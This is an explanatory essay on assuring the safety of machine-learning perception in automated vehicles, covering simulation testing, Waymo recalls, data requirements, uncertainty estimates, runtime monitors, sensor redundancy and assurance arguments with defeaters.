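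Simulation lets the company run all 2,100 overnight. ISO 34502, a standard on test scenarios, includes guidance for checking that a virtual test platform is good enough (ISO, 2022). These checks matter because a simulator reproduces only what its programmers put in. It may leave out the spray behind a lorry, or its pedestrians may never stop or turn back halfway across the road.

A simulator can match the average failure rate in track tests and still be a poor guide to which scenes are dangerous. Suppose the company stages 200 scenes with dummies on a closed track and recreates them in the simulator, and the detector misses ten dummies on the track and ten in the simulator. If only two of the misses occur in the same scenes, engineers would waste time on failures that exist only in the simulator and overlook eight that exist on the track.

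Engineers can also use simulation to search deliberately for dangerous scenarios. A genetic algorithm, for example, starts with random scenarios, keeps those in which the vehicle came closest to a crash, varies and combines them, and repeats this many times. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes this as an efficient way to uncover rare, high-risk events. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes a system that turns triggering conditions such as clutter, narrow passages and blocked views into simulated layouts, and flags a layout as unknown and unsafe if the vehicle's navigation software breaks a safety limit there. Both methods can find new hazards, but only by rearranging what the simulation already includes, so a search through arrangements of vans, people and rain will never produce a carriage.

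The search also distorts frequencies on purpose, so the share of its scenarios that end in a crash can't be used to estimate the crash rate on the road. Black-box tests have a related limit, according to Burton. They can uncover unknown triggering conditions, but they support only a limited argument about the remaining risk, because the operating domain is complex and a learned model's failures are not evenly spread.

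A causal model can help engineers estimate how often conditions occur together. Suppose the sun shines straight into the shuttle's camera in 2% of hours and the road is wet in 10%. Glare is worst when both happen at once, and multiplying the two figures gives 0.2% of hours. But the clouds that bring rain also hide the sun, so the two conditions probably coincide less often than that. Engineers can represent this in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The 2025 literature review includes a method that uses such networks for both known and unknown hazards. A network can have a catch-all entry for "any other cause", but engineers don't know what probability to give it.

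Only driving on real roads can regularly reveal hazards that nobody put into a list, simulator or model. Betschinske and colleagues examined ways of reducing the mileage needed to validate residual risk, using automatic emergency braking as their example. They found that every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace field testing. The other methods are still worth using first, since simulation can find hazards without endangering anyone.

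### Two Waymo recalls

Waymo's recalls show that all this work can miss hazardous conditions even at a company with far more resources than a town shuttle service. Most of the details come from reports Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, so the explanations of what went wrong are Waymo's own.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software already had features to stop its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. This change sometimes caused it to classify a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another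 priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September, its fleet monitoring picked up what engineers later identified as the first school bus event. In October, they investigated why cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. A media report about a Waymo that drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September, led NHTSA to open an investigation. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 13 million miles between mid-September and 30 October, when Waymo decided to deploy a fix outside its normal release schedule.

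In terms of the four areas, a known scenario that had apparently been safe became hazardous without anyone noticing. Any software update can cause this, so engineers have to repeat old tests on every new version. A simulation with one school bus might have exposed the flaw if it had run long enough for the car to start moving again.

All affected cars had the fix by 17 November 2025, and Waymo filed the recall in December, covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, but the problem continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the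 bus. The fix concerned the software's own behaviour, so it did not protect against a wrong answer from a person. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo's freeway recall of June 2026 began with planned closures in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. The software had given too much priority to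 avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software of 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Waymo learned of both forms of the problem from cars in service. They count as one condition or two depending on how engineers define the categories. An engineer who lists "closed freeway" as a single condition would have considered it dealt with in April, while one who lists ramp signs and lane cones separately would have had a reason to test the cones. The seven cars on 18 May also should not count as seven independent sightings in a Good–Turing estimate.

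The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones.

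School buses and roadworks are common, and the failures involving them kept recurring. This looks more like the vehicle with ten hazardous conditions than the one with 10,000. But recalls are a biased sample, because a failure that happens once in a billion miles rarely leads to one. The recalls are better evidence about the assumption that engineers can fix whatever they find. In both cases Waymo knew about the condition, had many examples of it and deployed a remedy, but its cars kept making the same kind of mistake.

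A system can also detect a hazardous condition and still respond unsafely. In April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit, an empty Waymo detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In November, its interim remedy for closed freeway lanes was to take its cars off freeways altogether. That broader restriction also protects against freeway hazards that nobody has listed.

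## Reducing uncertainty through design

When Waymo took its cars off freeways, it lowered the risk and made the remaining risk easier to estimate, since nobody had to predict how a car would behave at a closed freeway lane. Many design measures lower risk or make it easier to estimate, but not both.

Suppose tests suggest that when people step out, the shuttle's detector misses between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500 of them until the shuttle can no longer brake in time. If these misses were the only cause of injury, the service would cause between one serious injury per 20 million miles and one per 5 million, so the company could not support its claim of one per 10 million. A softer front that halved the share of misses ending in serious injury would move the range to between one per 40 million and one per 10 million, which would support the claim. The risk would be lower, but the engineers would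 know no more about the detector, and the top of the range would still be four times the bottom. More tests might instead narrow the original range to between one per 13 million miles and one per 11 million, which would also support the claim, although pedestrians would be no safer. Retraining the detector can lower the risk but raise the uncertainty, because the old tests were run on a network that is no longer in use.

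### Narrowing the task and the domain

The simplest way to deal with a poorly understood condition is often to avoid operating in it. In the earlier example of a detector tested mostly on summer images, the expected miss rate in December was 4.2%, and the miss rate for rainy nights was estimated from only 100 images. If the company stops the shuttles on rainy nights, the expected rate for the remaining December service falls to 2.75%, and the calculation no longer includes the least reliable estimate. If it runs them only in daylight, the expected rate is 0.5%, based on 9,000 images.

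A simpler task helps in the same way. A shuttle that stops behind a parked van and waits for a remote operator is slower than one that steers around the van, but its engineers don't have to show that it can judge the speed of oncoming traffic.

Passengers who can't take the shuttle on a wet evening may drive home instead, so a narrower domain doesn't always make the town safer. The shuttle also needs a way to detect when rain starts. The data have to match the domain too, and engineers can easily get this wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) defined an operating domain for a system that lands aircraft by camera. Only 64% of the 12,212 runway images in a public training set made for such systems fell inside that domain.

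### Requirements on data

Researchers at the University of York designed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to catch such mismatches. Engineers collect evidence for the safety case at each of six stages: defining the learned component's role, deriving its requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a detector for stop signs. It must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames. They translate these requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure that accounts for missed, false and badly placed detections. A detector can have a good average and still have a dangerous weakness, so the engineers also have to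 justify the claim that a detector with this score meets the original requirements.

The data must then satisfy four criteria. Relevant data resemble what the camera will record in service, so photographs from Germany are usable for British roads only after engineers remove the signs that Britain doesn't have. Accurate data have correct labels. Balanced data contain enough examples of each class, and complete data cover the conditions in which the detector has to work. Completeness is the most demanding criterion because the conditions combine in so many ways. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations, including some that are impossible. Where images of heavy rain are scarce, the engineers add synthetic ones, and the evidence then depends partly on how realistic the artificial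 rain is.

AMLAS also requires a set of verification images that the developers never see. This removes a bias from the estimated miss rate without changing the detector. Suppose the company trains 20 detectors that all miss 1% of people and tests each on 10,000 images. On average they miss 100 people, but if their counts vary independently, the luckiest of the 20 will miss only about 81. The company will naturally choose that one and believe it is better than the others, but on new images it would miss about 100 again. Paterson and colleagues want the verification images to include more than the usual share of difficult cases, so the miss rate on them must be reweighted to estimate the miss rate on the road.

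### What a robustness proof covers

Tests check only the images that somebody has collected. For some networks, engineers can also prove a result about every image close to a given one. If x is an image and M(x) the network's output for it, the network is locally robust at x if

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε

In the usual version, ε limits how much each number in the image may change. If each of the six million numbers in a video frame may go up or down by up to two brightness levels out of 255, the proof covers more than 5^6,000,000 frames, which is far beyond what any test programme could check.

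Nearly all of those frames look like the original with faint noise on it. If a pedestrian in a dark coat shifts by a single pixel in front of a white wall, the pixel values along the edge of the coat may change by 150 levels, which puts the new frame far outside the region the proof covers. An umbrella or a turned head changes even more. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of robustness is mathematically convenient but can lose the meaning that matters for safety, and that the methods do not yet scale to many of the networks industry uses. The proof also establishes only that the output stays the same, so if the detector misses the pedestrian in the original frame, it also misses her in every other frame the proof covers.

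Proofs about realistic changes to an image are more useful than proofs about pixel noise. A tool called DeepCert uses a mathematical model of fog to find how thick the fog can get before a network misclassifies an image. Engineers can compare that level with the thickest fog they expect in service, provided the model resembles real fog reasonably well.

A yes-or-no result also doesn't measure how often the network is wrong. One counterexample defeats the proof for a whole region, whether the network is wrong on half of the images there or on one in a trillion. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that every practical application tolerates some risk, so engineers should estimate the proportion of wrong outputs.

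### Adding up the regions

Their model combines such estimates over the whole input space. In simplified form,

probability of a wrong output on a random input = Σ wᵢλᵢ

where wᵢ is the probability that an input in service comes from region i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that region that the network gets wrong. The December calculation was a crude version with three regions: 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.2%. Dong and colleagues use much smaller regions, so small that all the inputs in one should have the same correct label. The engineers can then judge many nearby images from one that a person has labelled.

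This gives robustness evidence its proper weight, since a fragile region matters little if the shuttle almost never encounters it. Dong and colleagues also see their estimates as a source for the prior beliefs that conservative Bayesian inference needs. A shuttle company that claims 90% confidence before its road test could then support that claim with these estimates rather than its own opinion.

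But the weights wᵢ are as hard to know for tiny regions as for a whole street. And if 0.5% of frames in service come from regions without any tests, a cautious assessor has to allow that the network gets all of them wrong, so her upper bound on the error rate cannot fall below 0.5%. The model is designed for classifiers and gives an error rate per input, so the shuttle's engineers would still have to work out how errors cluster over successive frames.

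### Estimating uncertainty on the road

An average over all regions is little help to a shuttle driving through a downpour. The uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE introduced in 2019, estimates uncertainty for the current situation. It treats the network as a black box and bases its estimate on the conditions in which the network is operating.

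The engineers first list factors that affect input quality, such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. They run the network on images with known answers and build a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions about these factors that sorts the images into groups with similar error rates. Then they sort a fresh set of images with the tree, count the network's errors in each group and calculate an upper bound on the group's error rate at a chosen confidence level. In service, the software uses the tree to assign the current frame to a group and looks up that group's bound.

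The arithmetic is the same as for injury-free miles. If a group contains 200 images and the network gets all of them right, the upper bound on its error rate for that group is about 3.4% at 99.9% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 6,900 images with no errors.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a wrapper that uses successive images. The researchers took 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached a German traffic sign, and added rain, darkness, dirt and other defects in combinations based on weather records. The network misread 7.9% of single images. Taking the majority of its answers so far in each series reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average over ten images, and to 3.7% by the tenth. In 66% of cases the wrapper gave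 its lowest bound on the probability of error, which was 0.72% at 99.9% confidence.

They also tried multiplying the uncertainties of successive images, which assumes that the errors are independent. The results were badly overconfident, because dirt that spoils one image is still on the lens for the next. The real confidence is probably also lower than 99.9%, because bounds of this kind normally assume independent images, and all the calibration images were variations on 392 series.

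The shuttle then has to use the bound. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to do this, using the example of a convoy in which each vehicle estimates how much grip the one in front has. A leader with more grip can brake harder, so the follower needs a larger gap.

| How the follower treats the estimate of grip | Average gap required |
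|---|---|
| Ignore it and always assume the most grip possible | 14.7 m |
| Use it, but switch to the worst case when it is too uncertain | 12.6 m |
| Add a margin that grows with the uncertainty | 10.6 m |
| The same, with a looser limit while a driver is supervising | 10.4 m |

These figures come from a simulation with invented predictions, so they show how much good uncertainty estimates would help, not whether anyone can produce them. The simulation allowed an error probability of 1 in a million without a supervising driver and 1 in 100,000 with one. The best bound in the traffic-sign experiment was 720 times the 1 in 100,000 limit. Reaching that limit at the same confidence would take about 690,000 error-free images in each group.

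The shuttle's engineers would have to bound the probability that the path is not clear when the detector has marked nobody. They could not attach this bound to individual detections, because a missed person produces none. If the bound rose above a limit, the shuttle could slow to walking pace, which would leave time to brake even after a late detection.

The bounds apply only within the domain that the calibration images represent (*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, 2022). A wrapper therefore has a second part that checks whether the network is being used in its intended domain, either by comparing the conditions of use with fixed limits, such as a map of the route, or by measuring how much the current data resemble the development data. The traffic-sign experiment omitted this part and used only images from the intended domain, so it provides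 no evidence about what happens outside that domain.

A horse-drawn carriage on a bright, dry morning shows the difficulty. The shuttle is on its route and its lens is clean, so the decision tree puts the frame in the group with the lowest bound. Only the check for resemblance could flag the frame, and it might miss the carriage because most of the image is a familiar sunny street.

### Monitors and fallbacks

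A monitor is a separate component that watches the AI component during operation and triggers a safe response. A wrapper with a limit attached is one example. Dario and colleagues tested three other monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operating domain, the second compared the brightness, colour and texture of each image with those of the training images, and the third looked for unusual values inside the network. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data.

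| Monitors in use | Images with an error that got through | Good images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Internal values only | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The first two columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them. The three monitors together halved the number of errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have cut the errors to 12.0%, so most of the improvement came from using the network less. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories and counted even a slightly misplaced runway as an error. They conclude that the systems would still be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

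Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, report a much better result with a monitor that enforces a written rule. In their simulated car, the detector had to mark any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The detector broke the rule in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor flagged 29 of them. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, though a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6% is still possible. But Yang and Wang counted failures with the same rule that the monitor checked, so 29 out of 31 is not an independent measure of how many dangerous misses it would catch. In one scenario, low sun hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor reacted because the software had already been tracking her, but there would have been no track for someone who first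 stepped out during the glare.

A monitor also needs a fallback, a safe action for the vehicle to take after an alarm. The shuttle can stop, slow down or hand over to a simpler back-up controller. Stopping is easy to implement, but stopping on a level crossing increases the danger, and hard braking can throw passengers to the floor. At ten frames a second, a monitor that raises a false alarm once in 10,000 frames would stop each shuttle three or four times an hour if the alarms were spread out. The engineers could make the monitor wait for several bad frames in a row, but each extra frame leaves less distance for braking.

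### When the detector and the monitor miss the same person

Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 1 in 1,000 of the people who step out and the monitor misses 1 in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person with probability

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The detector alone does not meet the earlier target of 1 in 2,000 for long misses, but the pair seems to beat it by a factor of fifty.

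Now suppose that the monitor also uses a camera, and that low sun shines into both lenses in 1% of encounters. In glare, the detector misses 5% of people and the monitor misses half. Their overall miss rates are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so both do better than average the rest of the time. Their misses are independent within each row of the table.

| | Encounters per million | Missed by the detector | Missed by both |
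|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10,000 | 500 | 250 |
| No glare | 990,000 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 250 |

The pair misses 1 person in 4,000, which is 25 times as many as the simple multiplication gives. The monitor is still worth having, because the shuttle would not meet its target without it, but the margin has shrunk from a factor of fifty to a factor of two. Engineers could not detect this from the two components' overall miss rates.

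Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the effect through the correlation ρ between the two components' failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With miss rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the shuttle, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the joint miss rate from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 24,000. In the glare example, the correlation is about 0.08. At 0.31, the highest value possible with such unequal miss rates, the monitor would catch none of the detector's misses.

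Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of small networks that recognised handwritten letters or simple photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74. Using separate training images, different architectures and different starting values lowered it only to 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, probably because some pictures are hard for any network. Training the networks to fail on different pictures could remove the correlation, but it made each network worse. The exact figures from these toy problems won't apply to real street scenes, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a second network will fail independently of the first.

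A monitor that depends on the network it watches is even weaker. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the runway images, the detector made errors on 82% of them. The monitor of the detector's internal values caught only 6% of those errors, compared with 20% of errors on the clean images.

A different kind of sensor is a better remedy. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), radar is largely immune to poor lighting. If a radar monitor missed 1 person in 100 whether or not the sun was low, glare would no longer raise the rate of joint misses above 1 in 100,000. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that even sensors affected by the same weather make different mistakes. In fog, a camera may miss an object, while a lidar may report one that isn't there. This is plausible for fog, but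 a child behind a van is hidden from both the camera and the lidar. Sensors can also share faults unrelated to weather, such as a software error or clocks that have drifted apart.

Many vehicles merge camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the road. This works well when all the sensors are working, but *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that the sensors in such a system overlap without being independent, since mud on the camera can corrupt the shared picture. The alternative is to build two separate channels, for example one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, each able to drive the vehicle safely alone. Each channel then has less information, but engineers can test them separately.

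Testing the detector and monitor separately saves effort only if someone can justify treating their misses as independent. The detector would need about 3,000 encounters without a miss to support its own rate and the monitor about 300, while the pair tested together would need about 300,000. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes roughly as much data as testing the combined system, so statistics alone don't reduce the testing required. Engineers have to look for shared causes of misses one at a time and test the pair under each. In the glare example, a hundred staged encounters in low sun would have a 92% chance of producing at least one joint miss, while 3,000 ordinary encounters would have only about an even chance.

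## Assurance arguments and the search for reasons to doubt them

An assurance argument sets out, step by step, why evidence such as a hundred staged encounters in low sun supports a safety claim, so that readers can point to any step they doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the idea to the 1970s, when a new kind of safety case had to explain how the design, checks and tests together made a system safe. In the 1990s engineers began to organise this explanation around claims and draw it as a diagram.

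### Two notations and an argument for the detector

Engineers mostly draw these diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which differ more in vocabulary than in substance.

| Role in the argument | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| A statement to show | Goal | Claim |
| The reasoning from lower statements to a higher one | Strategy | Argument |
| Material that establishes facts | Solution | Evidence |
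| A statement taken as true without support | Assumption | Claim marked as an assumption |
| The reason why a step is acceptable | Justification | Side claim |
| The setting in which a statement applies | Context | Usually part of the claim's wording |

GSN has more kinds of element than CAE. It also lets several branches share one piece of context or evidence, as Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) note in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*. CAE traditionally uses a strict tree, which is easier to follow but awkward when several branches depend on the same assumption.

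An argument for the shuttle's pedestrian detector might look like this in CAE, with the context written out separately:

| Element | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | When people step out, the detector leaves at most 1 in 2,000 of them unmarked for more than a second | |
| Subclaim 1 | The scoring program found no miss longer than a second in 6,000 staged encounters | Recordings and the program's output |
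| Subclaim 2 | The scoring program recognises every such miss | Comparison with human reviewers |
| Subclaim 3 | The staged encounters resemble those on the route | A year of film from the route |
| Subclaim 4 | The shuttles use the detector and cameras that the company tested | Release records |
| Assumptions | The encounters are independent, and the shuttle can still brake after a miss of up to a second | |
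| Context | The route in daylight, without snow, at the shuttles' normal speed | |

A newer version of CAE allows only five kinds of step, which its designers found by analysing real safety cases. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used them in templates for autonomous systems, written for a British defence laboratory. The detector's argument uses four of them. The company first gave a precise meaning to the claim that the detector is good enough (concretion). It then took subclaim 1 directly from the recordings (evidence incorporation) and worked out what 6,000 clean encounters imply about the miss rate (calculation). Finally, it treated the detector on the track as equivalent to the detector on the road, a substitution that depends on subclaims 3 and 4. The fifth step, decomposition, would divide the top claim into parts, for example one for dry days and one for rain.

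### Where doubt can enter

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a 2011 proposal by Richard Hawkins and colleagues that engineers write a confidence argument separate from the safety argument. The safety argument links claims, context and evidence, and the confidence argument gives reasons to trust those links. The two connect at assurance claim points, which engineers mark on the diagram of the safety argument wherever they have asserted something that could be wrong.

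The engineers can be wrong about the context, the evidence or the inference. The context in the shuttle's argument includes daylight, but the last shuttle in December may leave after sunset. The recordings may be incomplete or the scoring faulty. Even if all four subclaims are true, they may not establish the top claim. At each point the engineers have to justify their assertion, identify what they still do not know, and explain why the remaining gap is too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues call such gaps assurance deficits. One deficit at subclaim 3 might be that a year of film contains only a few hundred encounters, too few to show how people behave in heavy rain.

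Keeping the two arguments apart makes the safety argument shorter and easier to read, but someone can then approve it without opening the document that contains the doubts.

### Defeaters

A deficit is a gap in what the engineers know, while a defeater is a specific reason why they may be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as film of the detector missing two people for several seconds last week. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a fault in the scoring program. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference from the evidence to the claim. Suppose the 6,000 encounters involved only 40 volunteers, who took 150 turns each. If the detector's misses depend entirely on who steps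 out, the company has only 40 independent trials, which rule out only miss rates above about 1 in 13. The conclusion would not follow even if every recording were genuine and correctly scored.

(Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for weak evidence as well, so the terms do not always match between papers.)

In eliminative argumentation, engineers build the assurance argument by searching for defeaters. They write down each reason why the system might be unsafe and try to show that it is mistaken. The evidence they use can have defeaters too, so they extend the diagram downwards until nobody can think of another doubt worth pursuing. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces the method to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 to establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein adapted the method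 to engineering.

Confidence should grow as defeaters are resolved, but nobody has defined by how much. One proposed score, called a Baconian probability, reports the number resolved out of the total, so 9|10 means nine out of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the score doesn't specify how much confidence should increase. It is also easy to inflate. A company with one serious defeater open out of ten could add 90 trivial ones, resolve them all and report 99|100. Engineers who search hardest for new problems would see their score fall until they resolved the ones they found.

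#### One defeater removed

Suppose the company has replaced its network with a larger one that processes five frames a second instead of ten. A reviewer asks whether anyone adjusted the scoring program and learns that nobody did. The program still flags a miss only after ten unmarked frames in a row, which now take two seconds instead of one, so it fails to flag misses that last between one and two seconds. This undermines subclaim 2, and the 6,000 clean encounters are weak evidence until someone resolves the problem.

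The engineers set the program to look for five frames. To check it, they delete the detector's marks from 200 recordings for periods of half a second to three seconds. The program flags every deletion longer than a second. They then rescore all 6,000 encounters and again find no long miss. They can now mark the defeater as addressed, and they keep it in the safety case for whoever next changes the frame rate. If the rescoring had found long misses, the company would have had to improve the detector or slow the shuttle, because rewriting the argument would not have helped.

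#### One defeater left as a residual doubt

Another reviewer doubts subclaim 3 because the volunteers knew that a shuttle was coming and stepped out on a signal. A man chasing his dog may crouch or turn back, and the detector may be worse at detecting him. The company cannot test this by startling people into a shuttle's path. People step out in front of its ten shuttles on the route about 365 times a year, so collecting 6,000 real encounters would take more than 16 years.

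The engineers judge that real encounters produce at most twice as many long misses as staged ones. They therefore weaken the top claim to 1 in 1,000. At that rate, missed pedestrians alone would use up the company's whole injury limit, so the company also lowers the shuttles' speed until 1 in 20 long misses causes a serious injury, instead of 1 in 10. This brings the risk from missed pedestrians back to its share of the limit.

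The true factor may still be larger than two. Nobody can rule this out before the service starts, so the company records it as a residual doubt for whoever has the authority to accept it. The company also decides beforehand to suspend the service if reviewers find two long misses in the first year. This rule protects against a gross error in the engineers' judgement but does little about a moderate one. If the true rate is 1 in 100, the rule has an 88% chance of catching the problem, but if the rate is 1 in 500, which is twice the permitted rate, the chance is only 17%. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a needless suspension is only about 5%.

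#### Keeping a record

Such decisions are of little use if the next team cannot find the reasons for them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and proposes a standard form for recording each defeater. The form covers what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, how engineers have responded, and whether it is open, mitigated or residual. On a card for the frame-rate problem, the company would list any change of network or camera as a trigger for review.

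One example is a drone that combines radio signals from other aircraft, radar and a camera to avoid collisions. The safety argument treated the three sources as a form of redundancy. When they disagreed, for instance in glare near the horizon, the drone switched back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it, and in two of eight test flights it manoeuvred late. The remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This is not possible on every model, so the card remains open and lists a residual risk of missed aircraft. A diagram with a box labelled "sensors may disagree" would have omitted most of this detail.

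Gohar and colleagues found that many published defeaters are too vague to use and amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They also warn that a company can document many minor doubts and leave out the serious ones. A form cannot prevent this practice, which they call "defeater hacking". They have tried the cards on examples but have not yet studied how other engineers use them.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, combines defeaters with stricter rules for reasoning and evidence. In most safety cases, the subclaims make the claim above them likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that true subclaims guarantee the claim above them.

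The shuttle's argument fails this check in two ways. First, a detector slightly worse than the limit allows can get through 6,000 encounters by luck, so the top claim should be only that the tests support the limit with 95% confidence. Second, the test could mislead in some way that the four subclaims and the assumptions do not cover, so the company has to add a side claim that the subclaims and assumptions cover every way the test could mislead. These changes make the step deductive and put all the uncertainty about overlooked problems in a single claim that a reviewer can challenge.

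An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that claim, but it does not make them false. If the staged encounters turn out to be unrealistic, the company has lost its grounds for believing that the detector is good enough, though the detector may still be good enough.

#### Weighing evidence

People can be confident in a claim after seeing the evidence simply because they were confident before. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how well the evidence separates the claim from its negation. One measure, which like the Good–Turing estimate comes from wartime codebreaking, is

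weight of evidence = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is its probability if C is false. A weight of zero means that the evidence is equally likely either way and should change nobody's mind.

Evidence can look strong but have no weight. Suppose the scoring program had agreed with human reviewers on 500 encounters recorded with the old network. That agreement would have zero weight for subclaim 2, because it would be just as likely whether or not the program worked at the new frame rate. The deleted marks are much better evidence, because a program that still looked for ten frames would have missed every deletion between one and two seconds long.

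The length of a test also matters. A clean run of 300 encounters is only 1.1 times as likely with a detector that misses 1 in 20,000 people for too long as with one that misses 1 in 2,000, while a clean run of 6,000 is about 15 times as likely. Once a test has gone well, however, another of the same kind will probably go well too. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking next for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, which usually means a different kind of evidence. For the shuttle, that might come from a radar that checks for people the detector has missed.

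They also separate what a piece of evidence measures from what engineers want to conclude from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to put more armour on its aircraft. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Abraham Wald realised that aircraft with many hits to the engines had not come back, so he advised putting armour where the returning aircraft had the fewest holes. Choosing the fuselage would have meant judging from the surviving aircraft alone. The shuttle company would make the same mistake if it judged the detector by a log that starts recording when the detector marks someone, because the log would leave out people the detector never marks.

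#### Can an argument for the shuttle be indefeasible?

Bloomfield and Rushby set a demanding standard for when to stop looking for doubts. The argument must be indefeasible, which means its developers have dealt with every doubt they identified and are confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. Residual doubts are allowed if people know about them and have consciously accepted them. In 2020 they added that indefeasibility is "lost when there may be doubts that we do not know about".

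Taken literally, this rules out any system on a public road, since there may always be a condition nobody has listed. The 2024 version requires only confidence that the remaining doubts would not change the decision, and is easier to defend. Bloomfield and Rushby were also writing mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls. Developers can understand nearly everything about how those systems work and what could go wrong, but nobody understands a learned detector in traffic that well.

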